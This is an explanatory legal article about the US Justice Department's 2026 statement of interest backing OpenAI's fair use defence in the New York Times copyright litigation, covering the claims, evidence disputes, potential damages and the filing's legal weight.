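# The US Justice Department's Fair Use Filing for OpenAI in the New York Times Copyright Case

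## The filing, the lawsuit and the copyright rules behind them

On 1 September 2026 the United States government sided with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the copyright litigation that The New York Times, other news publishers and a number of book authors have brought against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Justice Department lawyers filed the 19-page *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) with the federal district court in Manhattan. The *Statement* argues that a company may copy published text without the copyright owner's permission to train a large language model, the kind of software that runs ChatGPT, because such copying is fair use. Fair use is the defence in American copyright law that excuses some unlicensed copying.

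A statement of interest gives a court the government's view of a lawsuit to which the government is not a party. A federal statute lets the Justice Department file one without the judge's permission, but the judge does not have to agree with it. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) describes the filing as having "advisory rather than legal weight", and Matthew Sag, a law professor who shares most of the government's view, also writes that the judge is free to ignore it. The filing appears to be the first in which the US government has taken a position in any of the dozens of suits that copyright owners have brought over AI training.

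Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York presides over a multidistrict litigation, which gathers related federal suits before one judge for pretrial work. The Times sued in December 2023. *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (Richer, 2026) reports that the other plaintiffs include the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting, and writers such as the comedian Sarah Silverman. The Justice Department addressed its filing to all of these cases, though for simplicity it names only the Times and OpenAI.

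According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026), the filing arrived late in the evening as the litigation headed into summary judgment. At that stage, a judge can rule without a trial if no material fact is in real dispute. Stein had still not ruled on fair use as of 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

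Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose name comes first on the filing, wrote on X that the administration would never let a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" put the country at a disadvantage to its adversaries. Graham James, a spokesperson for the Times, told Richer that AI and creators could both thrive if AI companies would "pay fairly" for the work they build on.

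### How developers build a language model

The government's argument depends on separating the stages of a developer's work. The government took its description of those stages from *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, the April 2025 opinion in which Stein, of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, decided which of the newspapers' claims could go forward. He described a language model as receiving a piece of text and producing more text by predicting the words most likely to come next.

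The developer first collects and stores a vast quantity of writing, much of it scraped from websites, and assembles it into datasets. The newspapers allege that large amounts of their journalism are in WebText, which they say OpenAI built from millions of links that Reddit users had posted, and in Common Crawl, a third party's "copy of the Internet".

The newspapers say that, to train a model, OpenAI stores copies of articles in computer memory, converts the text into numbers and gives the model part of an article. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical settings that determine its predictions, so that the model predicts the next word accurately. For example, if an article contains "The council voted on Tuesday to raise property taxes" and the model rates "values" as the most likely word after "property", the adjustment makes "taxes" slightly more likely the next time. After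 a great many adjustments, the model can continue text that was not in its training data. A developer can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a chosen type of writing to bring its output closer to that writing's content or style.

At the output stage, the model generates a reply to a user's question. The newspapers allege that some replies regurgitate their articles, meaning that the model reproduces training text word for word or nearly so. They also complain about retrieval, in which ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot searches the web to answer a question and draws on the pages it finds. Retrieval can use articles published after training ended, and it involves a different kind of copying from the copying done in training.

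Stein counted two stages, with collection as the opening part of training. The Justice Department made collection a stage of its own, and then confined its argument to the middle one: copying works in order to feed them into the model. It also introduced the description as something the court had "explained". Stein was in fact summarising the plaintiffs' complaints, which a judge has to assume are true when a defendant asks for dismissal. He had made no findings about how OpenAI's systems work. (Both he and the Department use "pre-training" as another name for collection, although engineers normally keep that word for the first and largest round of training.)

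### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights. The most important here is the right to reproduce the work, which applies whether or not anybody reads the copy. A developer that copies a whole article onto its servers to train a model therefore needs either permission or a defence.

Copyright protects only expression, which includes the author's words and any original selection or arrangement of material. Anyone may use the facts and ideas in a work. The leading case is *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural had compiled a telephone directory for its area, and Feist copied many of the listings into a competing directory. The Court held that names, towns and telephone numbers in alphabetical order contained nothing original, so Rural could not stop the copying, however much work it had put into compiling the listings.

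This rule fits journalism awkwardly because so much of journalism's cost goes into finding facts. If the Times spends six months establishing that an official took bribes, a rival can report the bribes in its own words within the hour, but it cannot reprint the Times's paragraphs. Copyright doesn't protect genres either, so no newspaper can own the restaurant review or the investigative series. Courts usually decide whether a later text has taken protected expression by asking whether it is substantially similar to the original. Stein applied that test in this litigation when he dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim over abridgements of its articles. He held that the abridgements were not substantially similar to the articles.

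The distinction does not settle the training question, because a developer copies all of an article's expression even if it wants only the facts and the patterns of language.

### Fair use and its four factors

Judges developed the fair use defence, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. The section names criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. The list is open-ended, and the House committee that reported the bill wrote that it had no wish to "freeze the doctrine", least of all during rapid technological change. Congress instead directed courts to consider four factors:

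1. **The purpose and character of the use**, including whether it is commercial. A critic who quotes an editorial in order to take its reasoning apart has a stronger claim than a website that reposts the editorial for the same readers.
2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** A plain report of a council vote gets less protection than a comic essay, because more of the report is fact.
3. **The amount and substantiality of the portion used.** A blogger who quotes two sentences of a long investigation is on safer ground than one who pastes in the whole of it.
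4. **The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.** A free copy of an article from behind a paywall can cost the newspaper a subscription by taking the article's place.

Much of the dispute over the first factor is about transformative use, the courts' term for a use that has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Quoting a work to criticize it is transformative, unlike reposting it.

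The Supreme Court requires judges to weigh the four factors together in light of the purposes of copyright, which the Constitution describes as promoting "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". A use with a new purpose is less likely to replace the original, so a strong showing on the first factor tends to help on the fourth. A defendant can copy an entire work and still win if the public never receives a substitute for it. The Supreme Court once called the fourth factor the most important and later stressed the first as well. The Justice Department expects the second and third to play little part in this case, though it thinks both probably favour OpenAI.

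### Which rulings bind the judge

The Copyright Act does not mention language models, so both sides argue largely from earlier cases, some of which carry more force than others. *Which Court is Binding* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) describes a federal system with 94 district courts at the bottom, the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court at the top. Twelve of the courts of appeals each oversee the district courts of one region. Stein's court is in the Second Circuit, so he must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit's court of appeals.

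Everything else is persuasive authority, which Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2017) defines as law that a court may follow but does not have to. This includes rulings from other circuits, however senior the court, and decisions by fellow district judges. The Second Circuit held that district judges' decisions "create no rule of law binding on other courts", as quoted in Robins Kaplan's *Because Someone Said So, That’s Why* (2015). Even when a court's rulings are binding, a judge must follow only what that court needed to decide. Lawyers call its other remarks dicta, and a judge may set them aside.

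The rulings that come up most often in the argument over the filing divide as follows.

| Ruling | The copying at issue | Court | Binds Judge Stein? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) | A pop song, for a parody | Supreme Court | Yes |
| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Software code, for a smartphone platform | Supreme Court | Yes |
| *Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) | A photograph, for a portrait licensed to a magazine | Supreme Court | Yes |
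| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015) | Whole books, for a search tool | Second Circuit | Yes |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Books, to train language models | Northern District of California | No |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) | Books, to train language models | Northern District of California | No |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026) | Editors' summaries of points of law, to train a legal search engine | Third Circuit | No |

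None of the binding decisions in the table concerns AI training. The table's two decisions on language models come from California trial judges, whose rulings diverged. The Justice Department took its most emphatic descriptions of training from those rulings, including "transformative—spectacularly so". For the legal tests, it relied mainly on the Supreme Court and *Authors Guild*.

The Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* on 29 September, four weeks after the filing, and ruled against Ross, the defendant. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Writing for the court, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross had set out to compete directly with the owner of the material. Ross's system also generated no text of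 its own and returned only passages from existing judicial opinions. Stein can adopt the Third Circuit's reasoning, distinguish the case on those facts, or decline to follow it.

### The government's argument in outline

Put as a series of premises, the Justice Department's case runs as follows.

1. **Courts judge fair use one use at a time.** Copying that is fair for one purpose may be unfair for another, so a court has to examine the specific use that the plaintiff challenges.
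2. **Training is its own use.** Copying an article to feed it through a model is distinct from acquiring the article beforehand and from anything the model later writes for a user. If an output reproduces the article, that output raises a separate legal question.
3. **Training is highly transformative.** The Times publishes articles to inform and entertain readers, whereas OpenAI copies them so that a model can learn statistical patterns in written language. Beside that difference in purpose, OpenAI's commercial motive counts for little.
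4. **Training causes no market harm that copyright recognises.** The relevant harm arises when a use gives the public a significant substitute for the author's protected expression. Training reveals nothing to the public. Later outputs that compete with an article without substantially resembling it do not cause that kind of harm either.
5. **The public benefits of training outweigh any harm.** Even if a court did count some loss from competition, language models help people to write, create and do research, and they serve national security.
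6. **Training a language model on copyrighted text is therefore fair use**, and a court would be wrong to impose liability so broad that developers generally could not train models without licences.

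## The newspapers' claims and where the case stands

The Justice Department took a position only on the copying of text to train a model. The publishers are also suing over how OpenAI gathered the articles, what it removed from them before training, how ChatGPT fetches newer ones and what it shows to users. Stein has dismissed several of these claims since 2025, but he has not yet ruled on the main one or the fair use defence.

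### Who is suing

Five groups of news publishers are suing, and they now file many of their court papers jointly. The Times sued on 27 December 2023. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, the Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024, more than half of the 10.8 million works the publishers have listed.

Eight regional newspapers, including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, also sued on 30 April 2024. They are known in the court papers as the Daily News plaintiffs. Two investigative newsrooms, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting (which publishes Mother Jones magazine), sued that year too. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, PCMag, IGN and Mashable, sued in April 2025.

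Book authors are also suing OpenAI, which they accuse of downloading pirated copies of their books as well as training on them. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, brought its case in September 2023, three months before the Times sued, and the novelists George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult are among those taking part. The authors want to sue on behalf of a class, meaning everyone in the same position, but the judge had not given the required approval by 20 November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026).

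In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen of these suits and sent them to Stein (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who assists Stein, handles disputes over evidence.

### What the publishers claim

**Direct infringement** is the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft themselves copied articles without permission. It covers the copies OpenAI made when it scraped websites, the copies it fed through its models, the pages ChatGPT and Copilot retrieve, and any article text that appears in an answer. Fair use is a defence to this claim.

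OpenAI tried early on to have the oldest part of the case dismissed as too late. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and OpenAI had assembled the training data for GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2019 and 2020. In the Second Circuit, however, the three years start when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it. OpenAI pointed to a November 2020 Times article reporting that GPT-3 had analysed nearly a trillion words from blogs, social media and the rest of the internet. Stein held in the Southern District of New York's *Opinion* (2025), issued on 4 April, that this article did not show that the Times should have known about the copying of its own articles. He added that later evidence might still support OpenAI's argument.

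**Contributory infringement** means helping someone else infringe. The publishers pleaded it as a fallback for the output stage, to hold OpenAI and Microsoft liable for supplying the tool if a court decided that the ChatGPT user, not OpenAI, made the infringing copy. The claim survived in April 2025 because the Second Circuit's test at the time required only that a defendant who contributed to the infringement knew of it or had reason to know.

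The Supreme Court changed the test for contributory infringement in 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music. *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) explains that the Court rejected liability based on knowledge and material contribution, and required intent. The Times gave up the claim against OpenAI in June. It then tried a new version against Microsoft that focused on training rather than outputs, alleging that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models and had given OpenAI access to copyrighted works.

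On 6 August, Stein refused to let the newspapers add a new contributory infringement claim. He found no good cause for adding a new theory so late, and he dismissed the old versions of the claim with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reproduces his order, which gave the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs fifteen days to file complaints without the dismissed claims. The Times's third amended complaint is now before him.

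**Removal of copyright information** is a separate claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids anyone to intentionally remove details such as a work's title, author or copyright notice if they have reason to know that doing so will help or hide infringement. The claim concerns a step between collection and training, when OpenAI runs scripts that extract readable text from web page code. In April 2025 Stein let the Daily News plaintiffs and the Center for Investigative Reporting pursue it against OpenAI. He dismissed it against Microsoft. He also dismissed the Times's version but left the paper free to plead it again.

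OpenAI answers that its scripts extract usable language and leave out the rest, so a lost byline is a side effect. It also argues that if training is fair use, there is no infringement that the removal could help or hide. A win for OpenAI on training could therefore defeat this claim too.

The publishers have brought several smaller claims as well, most of which have failed.

| Claim | What it attacks | Status |
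|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Collection, training, retrieval and outputs | Alive |
| Contributory infringement | Outputs, through the acts of users | Dismissed, August 2026 |
| Removal of copyright information | Processing of text before training | Alive against OpenAI |
| Distributing copies without that information | Outputs, and copies passed between the defendants | Dismissed, April 2025 |
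| Circumventing robots.txt (Ziff Davis only) | Collection | Dismissed, December 2025 |
| Unfair competition by misappropriation | Use of news content and product recommendations | Dismissed, April 2025 |
| Trademark dilution | Use of the publishers' names | Dismissed, August 2026 |

The unfair competition claim came closest to protecting the facts that reporters find. It relied on an old "hot news" doctrine against rivals who free-ride on fresh reporting. With it gone, the newspapers have to show copying of their expression. (The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs also pleaded vicarious infringement, which makes a company answer for infringement that it profited from and could have stopped. The defendants did not challenge that claim in the 2025 round.)

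### The fight over the evidence

Only OpenAI has full records of its training data and of ChatGPT's responses to users. Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, became a long dispute over those records.

The first dispute was over training data, which OpenAI let the publishers search on machines it controlled. In late 2024 the Times accused OpenAI of destroying data on one of the machines. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI says that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to run its searches again. OpenAI also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how much Times staff used OpenAI's models.

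The larger dispute was over chat logs, which show how often ChatGPT reproduces articles for real users. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations users had chosen to erase. Stein upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended in October under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

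By then the two sides were fighting over how many logs the publishers could see. OpenAI says that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers agreed to a sample of 20 million, but say they did so only because OpenAI misdescribed what it could search. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so in November 2025. In its December appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) objected on grounds of privacy and proportionality, arguing that the users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI lost the appeal and handed over the sample after removing identifying details.

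In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to block regurgitation, and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding whether to punish OpenAI for its conduct in discovery.

The publishers returned to that question on 9 July in a motion for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of misleading the court for two years (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They quote OpenAI's lawyers telling the court in September 2024 that the company did "not currently have tools to search" its training data efficiently. They also quote a May 2025 declaration by Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, that OpenAI's existing infrastructure could not search a large set of logs for specific content. Monaco gave a second deposition in April 2026, after the court found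 him ill-prepared for the first. According to the publishers, he then admitted that OpenAI could run such searches and had already done so before the first newspaper sued.

The newspapers also accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of logged conversations, some after the court had told it to stop. They say OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations they had selected for the sample and redacted the rest so heavily that they were at first unusable.

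The publishers asked the court to:

1. bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose;
2. find that the logs contain, or would have shown, substantial and systematic use and regurgitation of the newspapers' articles;
3. bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
4. tell the jury about these findings and that they are binding;
5. make OpenAI pay the publishers' legal and expert costs.

OpenAI's public chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to the end of October 2026, does not mention this motion and presents the fight over logs as a defence of users' privacy. That responds to the complaint about chats that users had asked to delete, but not to the complaint about searching. The September 2024 statement about searching is weaker evidence than the publishers suggest, because OpenAI said then that a search would be slow but did not say it was impossible. The 2025 declaration was more definite.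 How badly it misled the court depends on Monaco's testimony, most of which is redacted in the public version of the motion.

The motion matters to fair use because OpenAI relies on the 20 million logs to show that regurgitation is very rare. Its expert found 24 verbatim instances in them. If the court grants the first request, OpenAI loses that evidence. If it grants the second and third, the case proceeds on the assumption that regurgitation was substantial.

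### What each side wants Stein to decide

OpenAI, Microsoft, the news publishers and the authors all asked for summary judgment on 4 September, in the same week as the government's filing. Stein can deny every motion and leave the disputed facts to a jury.

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its motion in the news cases, asks for three rulings. The Justice Department's argument supports only the first, that training on the newspapers' articles was fair use.

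The second concerns Browse, OpenAI's name for ChatGPT's retrieval feature. When a question needs current information, ChatGPT turns it into a search query and sends it to Microsoft's Bing, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT picks the pages that look useful, requests them, takes relevant excerpts and writes an answer with links to its sources. OpenAI says that more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about at this stage were only Bing's snippets. It asks Stein to rule that Browse is fair use because it extracts facts or, alternatively, that the publishers had given an implied license for the copying.

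The implied licence argument depends on robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the automated visitors it wants to keep out. OpenAI announced Browse in March 2023, named its crawler and said the crawler would respect such files. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the paper waited nearly a year to block the crawler. OpenAI argues that it could reasonably take the absence of a block as consent, and cites *Field v. Google*, a 2006 Nevada decision about a search engine's stored copies of web pages.

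The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They say they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The Times has a good point about the lawsuit. It sued in December 2023 but did not set its servers to refuse Browse's requests outright until April 2024, and OpenAI can hardly have believed between those dates that the paper consented.

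An earlier ruling by Stein also complicates OpenAI's position. Ziff Davis had claimed that ignoring robots.txt amounted to breaking a digital lock. Stein dismissed the claim because, as Kang quotes him, robots.txt directives "are merely requests". OpenAI now wants him to treat the absence of a request as permission, which is compatible with that ruling but does not follow from it.

Third, OpenAI asks for judgment on the claim about removed copyright information. OpenAI says any output resembling an article would need its own analysis, and it does not ask for a ruling that every ChatGPT answer was lawful. Even a complete win on this motion could therefore leave the publishers with claims over particular outputs.

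Microsoft asked for judgment on every claim the Times and the Daily News plaintiffs brought against it. It also argues that training the model behind Copilot on books and news was fair use, as Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports.

The publishers want the opposite ruling on fair use and a finding that the defendants are liable. Accounts differ on the scope of their motion. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes it as covering only training. PPC Land lists five stages in the publishers' 92-page brief: acquisition, training, "grounding" (their word for building an answer on retrieved pages), outputs, and a fifth that is redacted in the public version. It adds that the publishers are seeking judgment on grounding and outputs only against Microsoft for now, because they want the sanctions motion decided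 before they do so against OpenAI. This explains most of the difference, since the motion against OpenAI is mainly about how the company obtained the articles and trained on them.

The publishers' clearest example of how OpenAI acquired articles is a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. OpenAI obtained it from a consortium that supplies language data to researchers, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial education, research and technology development. OpenAI says it did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the collection, but that does not rule out other uses.

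The Times and the Daily News plaintiffs ask Stein for judgment only on those of the 10.8 million articles where the defendants' copy closely matches the original, and would leave the rest to a jury. An article qualifies if at least 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two texts share an unbroken run of 16 words. The first test is stricter than requiring 80% of the individual words to match. "The council voted on Tuesday to raise property taxes" contains seven three-word sequences, and changing "property" to "sales" breaks two of them, lowering the match to 71%. In a full-length article, though, a few changed words would make little difference.

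The newspapers also want partial judgment on the removal claim and a ruling that damages be calculated per article, not per newspaper issue. The authors' motion asks Stein to hold that downloading pirated books and making further copies for training were not fair use, according to MLex's *OpenAI built models on 'mass piracy' posing 'existential threat'* (2026).

Both sides filed oppositions on 23 October. The publishers argued that training and retrieval serve the same purpose as their articles, to deliver news to readers, and that the defendants have the burden of disproving market harm. OpenAI opposed the publishers' motion, arguing that the publishers confuse training with Browse, the part of ChatGPT that can discuss current events. It also denied bypassing paywalls and said it had used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' websites.

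### How much money is at stake

A copyright owner who wins can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of lost income. They range from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The owner gets one award per work, however many times the defendant copied it, so an article that OpenAI used for both GPT-3 and GPT-4 counts once.

The total therefore depends mostly on how many works the court counts.

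| Works counted | At $750 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| All 10.8 million articles listed | $8.1 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| The 6.3 million in training data | $4.7 billion | $945 billion |
| The Times's 6.03 million articles | $4.5 billion | $905 billion |
| About 35,400 daily issues of the Times, 1928 to 2024 | $27 million | $5.3 billion |

The right-hand column shows the most the defendants could owe, assuming that they infringed wilfully every time and that a jury awarded the maximum for every work. The left-hand column is more informative because it uses the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, and a jury that found infringement could not normally award less. Even that minimum comes to $8.1 billion, which is a serious threat to the defendants.

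OpenAI disputes the number of works. It says that the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million of the articles in its training data, and that there is no evidence that it copied the other 4.5 million. Excluding those alone would cut the minimum damages by $3.4 billion. OpenAI also disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether the publishers registered them.

Only the owner of a copyright can sue over it, and newspapers print many pieces they may not own, such as wire reports, syndicated columns and freelance essays. An owner can generally collect statutory damages only for a work registered before the infringement began. For other articles, the publisher may still recover its actual losses, but it would have to prove them. Confirming ownership and registration can require checking old contracts and registration records, which is slow for millions of articles.

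Counting by issue would reduce the total far more. The Copyright Act treats all the parts of a compilation as one work when a court calculates damages, and a newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. The last row of the table shows the effect if the Times had published one issue a day and every issue contained an article in the case. Its minimum would fall from $4.5 billion to about $27 million, or by more than 99%. (The row leaves out articles that appeared only online.)

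The Second Circuit has applied the compilation rule to music. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), it allowed only one award per album where the owners had issued the songs as albums. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), it allowed separate awards for songs that the owners had also sold individually. The Times can argue that readers now open its articles one at a time on its website. But OpenAI says two-thirds of the Times articles in the case were issued in print before 1981.

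### Where the case stands

Stein approved 56 amicus briefs on 6 November. Outsiders file these to try to influence the ruling, and they need the judge's permission to do so. Kang, whose organisation Authors Alliance filed one, reports that 29 support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. She thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case at the trial level.

The only other change to the written record since September came in October, when the court granted OpenAI's motion to strike over a study with undisclosed funding from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The plaintiffs withdrew the study.

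OpenAI and Microsoft have asked to argue their motions in person. No hearing date or summary judgment ruling had appeared by late November 2026. When the parties filed their motions, Axios expected Stein to decide within months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027 (*Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*).

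## What a federal statement of interest is and what weight it carries

The Justice Department filed a 19-page statement of interest in the New York litigation, although the government has no claim or defence in the case. Federal law allows the department to submit its views to a court but does not require judges to follow them, so the filing can help OpenAI only as far as Judge Stein finds it persuasive.

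### The statute and how it works

The Department's authority comes from a one-sentence statute, 28 U.S.C. § 517. The Attorney General may send the Solicitor General (the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court) "or any officer of the Department of Justice" to any state or district to attend to the federal government's interests in a lawsuit before a federal or state court, or to attend to "any other interest of the United States."

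Congress enacted this version in 1966, but it comes from the Revised Statutes, a compilation of federal law from the 1870s. Its wording reflects its age, since it is about sending lawyers to places and doesn't mention written statements. It also contains no test for what counts as an interest. The Department used the first four pages of its filing to explain its interest, naming the country's lead in AI, national security and the correct reading of federal law.

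Section 517 sets no deadline for filing and does not require a judge's permission. In a footnote, the US Department of Justice supported that reading by citing decisions from federal trial courts in Michigan, Ohio and Florida, including the Florida case *Gil v. Winn-Dixie Stores* (2017). Those decisions do not bind Judge Stein, but the statute's text supports them.

The Department sometimes asks for permission to file anyway. In 2009, before commenting on a settlement between Google and the Authors Guild, it wrote to the judge, who gave it until 18 September (Clopper, 2009). In 2020 it sought leave to file in *Continental v. Avanci*, a dispute over patent licences for cars, and the plaintiff opposed the request. A judge still controls the timetable of a case and need not delay a ruling for a late statement.

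A statement of interest is easy to confuse with three other ways in which the government can influence a dispute.

| Device | Does the judge have to allow it? | Does the government become a party? | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of interest | No | No | None of its own |
| Amicus brief | Normally, in a trial court | No | None of its own |
| Intervention | Usually | Yes, so it can gather evidence and appeal | The judgment binds the government too |
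| Agency rule | No, because the agency acts outside the lawsuit, usually after taking public comments | No | Can bind the public, if Congress gave the agency the power to make it |

The difference between the first two rows matters only in Stein's court, because the federal government can file an amicus brief without permission in the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. If Stein rules against OpenAI, the Department cannot appeal because it is not a party, but if OpenAI appeals, the Department can make the same argument to the Second Circuit.

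Another footnote protects the government from copyright claims over OpenAI's copying. Under section 1498 of Title 28, a copyright owner cannot sue a company that copied a work for the government with the government's authorisation or consent. The owner must instead sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. OpenAI has government customers, and the Department was telling the court that AI training serves national security, so a defendant might have argued that it had copied on the government's behalf.

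The Department closed off that argument. It wrote that it "does not contend" that the government authorised or consented to any of the copying, or that any of it was for the benefit of the United States in the sense of section 1498. This is consistent with the rest of the filing, because a company can produce something useful to the country without working for the government. The Department is therefore supporting OpenAI's fair use argument without accepting any share of the liability if that argument fails.

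### How the Department uses these statements

Sag writes that the government uses statements of interest sparingly, usually when it thinks a private suit affects important national interests. They are rare as a share of all federal civil suits, but at least one part of the Justice Department now files them routinely. The Antitrust Division's list, *Statements of Interest*, has two entries from 2009 and 2010 and then none until 2018. It has 18 for 2019, 13 for 2025 and ten for 2026 up to early July.

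Most of the entries concern private antitrust suits over products and services such as frozen potatoes, sugar, health insurance and estate agents' commissions. The Department enforces the antitrust laws, so it can draw on its experience of applying the same statutes. But Congress left the enforcement of civil copyright law to copyright owners. The Department prosecutes criminal infringement and defends the government when owners sue it, but it does not run the copyright system.

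The list also includes a statement in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Department and the Federal Trade Commission filed it on 10 January 2025, ten days before the administration changed. The September filing was therefore not the Department's first in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Some recent statements involve the press. *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026), an Axios article, cites one from 2025 that supported an antitrust claim by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group, against several news outlets, with the Washington Post's publisher as the first named defendant. It also cites a September 2026 statement in which the Department backed the media company Paramount Skydance, which wanted the states suing to block its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery to post a bond.

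Fischer and Flynn see a pattern of the Justice Department helping AI firms, media allies and litigants who target certain outlets. The cases they chose fit this pattern, but the Antitrust Division's list includes dozens of statements unrelated to the media. The pattern is a reason to read the filing with some suspicion, since the President has sued the newspaper that is the best-known plaintiff, but it has no bearing on whether the legal argument is right.

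### Earlier federal positions on copyright

The filing may be the government's first in the AI copyright cases, but the government has taken positions in other copyright cases. In the best-known earlier ones, it supported the copyright owners.

The closest precedent comes from the same courthouse, where the Authors Guild and a group of publishers sued Google for scanning millions of library books without permission. In 2008 the two sides proposed a class action settlement that went well beyond the scanning. Google would have needed permission to display books still in print, but it could have sold access to out-of-print books unless their owners objected. Many of those owners would never have heard of the deal. Some held rights in orphan works, whose owners nobody can find even after a diligent search.

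In the Justice Department's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2009), the government told Judge Denny Chin that the settlement as drafted did not meet the legal standards he had to apply. It raised three groups of concerns:

- **Class actions.** The authors and publishers who negotiated the deal might not fairly represent foreign owners or the owners of out-of-print books.
- **Copyright.** The settlement cut against the general rule that owners decide for themselves "whether and how to exploit their own works".
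- **Antitrust.** Only one competitor, Google, would have had authority to use a vast range of books, above all the orphan works.

The Department praised the project's potential to offer free search across millions of books and asked the judge to encourage further talks. After the parties revised the deal, the Justice Department (2010) filed a second statement. In a press release that day, it acknowledged "substantial progress" but said problems remained in all three areas. Chin rejected the revised settlement in 2011. The government was one of many objectors, so nobody can say how much its view contributed to the decision.

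The only question at that point was whether to approve the deal, so neither the Department nor Chin had to decide whether Google's scanning was fair use. Citing the 2009 statement as a federal position against fair use would therefore be wrong. The Second Circuit later held in *Authors Guild v. Google* that the scanning was fair use.

However, the Department has used one argument both against and in favor of a technology company. In 2009 it wrote that disposing of the rights to millions of works at once is typically a job for legislation, which counted against the technology company. In 2026 it again wrote that rewriting copyright for a new technology is a job for elected representatives, but this time to oppose a theory of market harm that would help the publishers. A publisher could reply that excusing the unlicensed copying of 10.8 million articles is also a large policy choice for a court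 to make.

The Solicitor General filed amicus briefs on the merits in the Supreme Court's two most recent fair use cases. In *Google v. Oracle*, the first Trump administration supported Oracle and argued that Google's copying of software code was not fair use, but the Court ruled for Google, 6–2. In *Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, the Biden administration supported the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith, against the foundation's fair use defence, and she won, 7–2.

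The filing depends heavily on both decisions. The Department calls *Google v. Oracle* "instructive" on transformative use and quotes it again in the closing paragraph, without mentioning that the Court had rejected the government's own argument in that case. Relying on the decision is not improper, since the ruling applies to the losing side too. The Department's position is more consistent with the one the government took in *Warhol*. There, the government asked the Court to judge the particular use that Goldsmith challenged, the licensing of a portrait to a magazine, rather than Andy Warhol's work as a whole, and the Court did so. The Department now uses the same principle to separate training from a model's later output.

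The second Trump administration had also backed a technology company against copyright owners before September. The Solicitor General supported the internet provider in *Cox v. Sony*, a case that did not involve fair use. The ruling in that case led to the Times losing its contributory infringement claim.

### Who signed it and who knew

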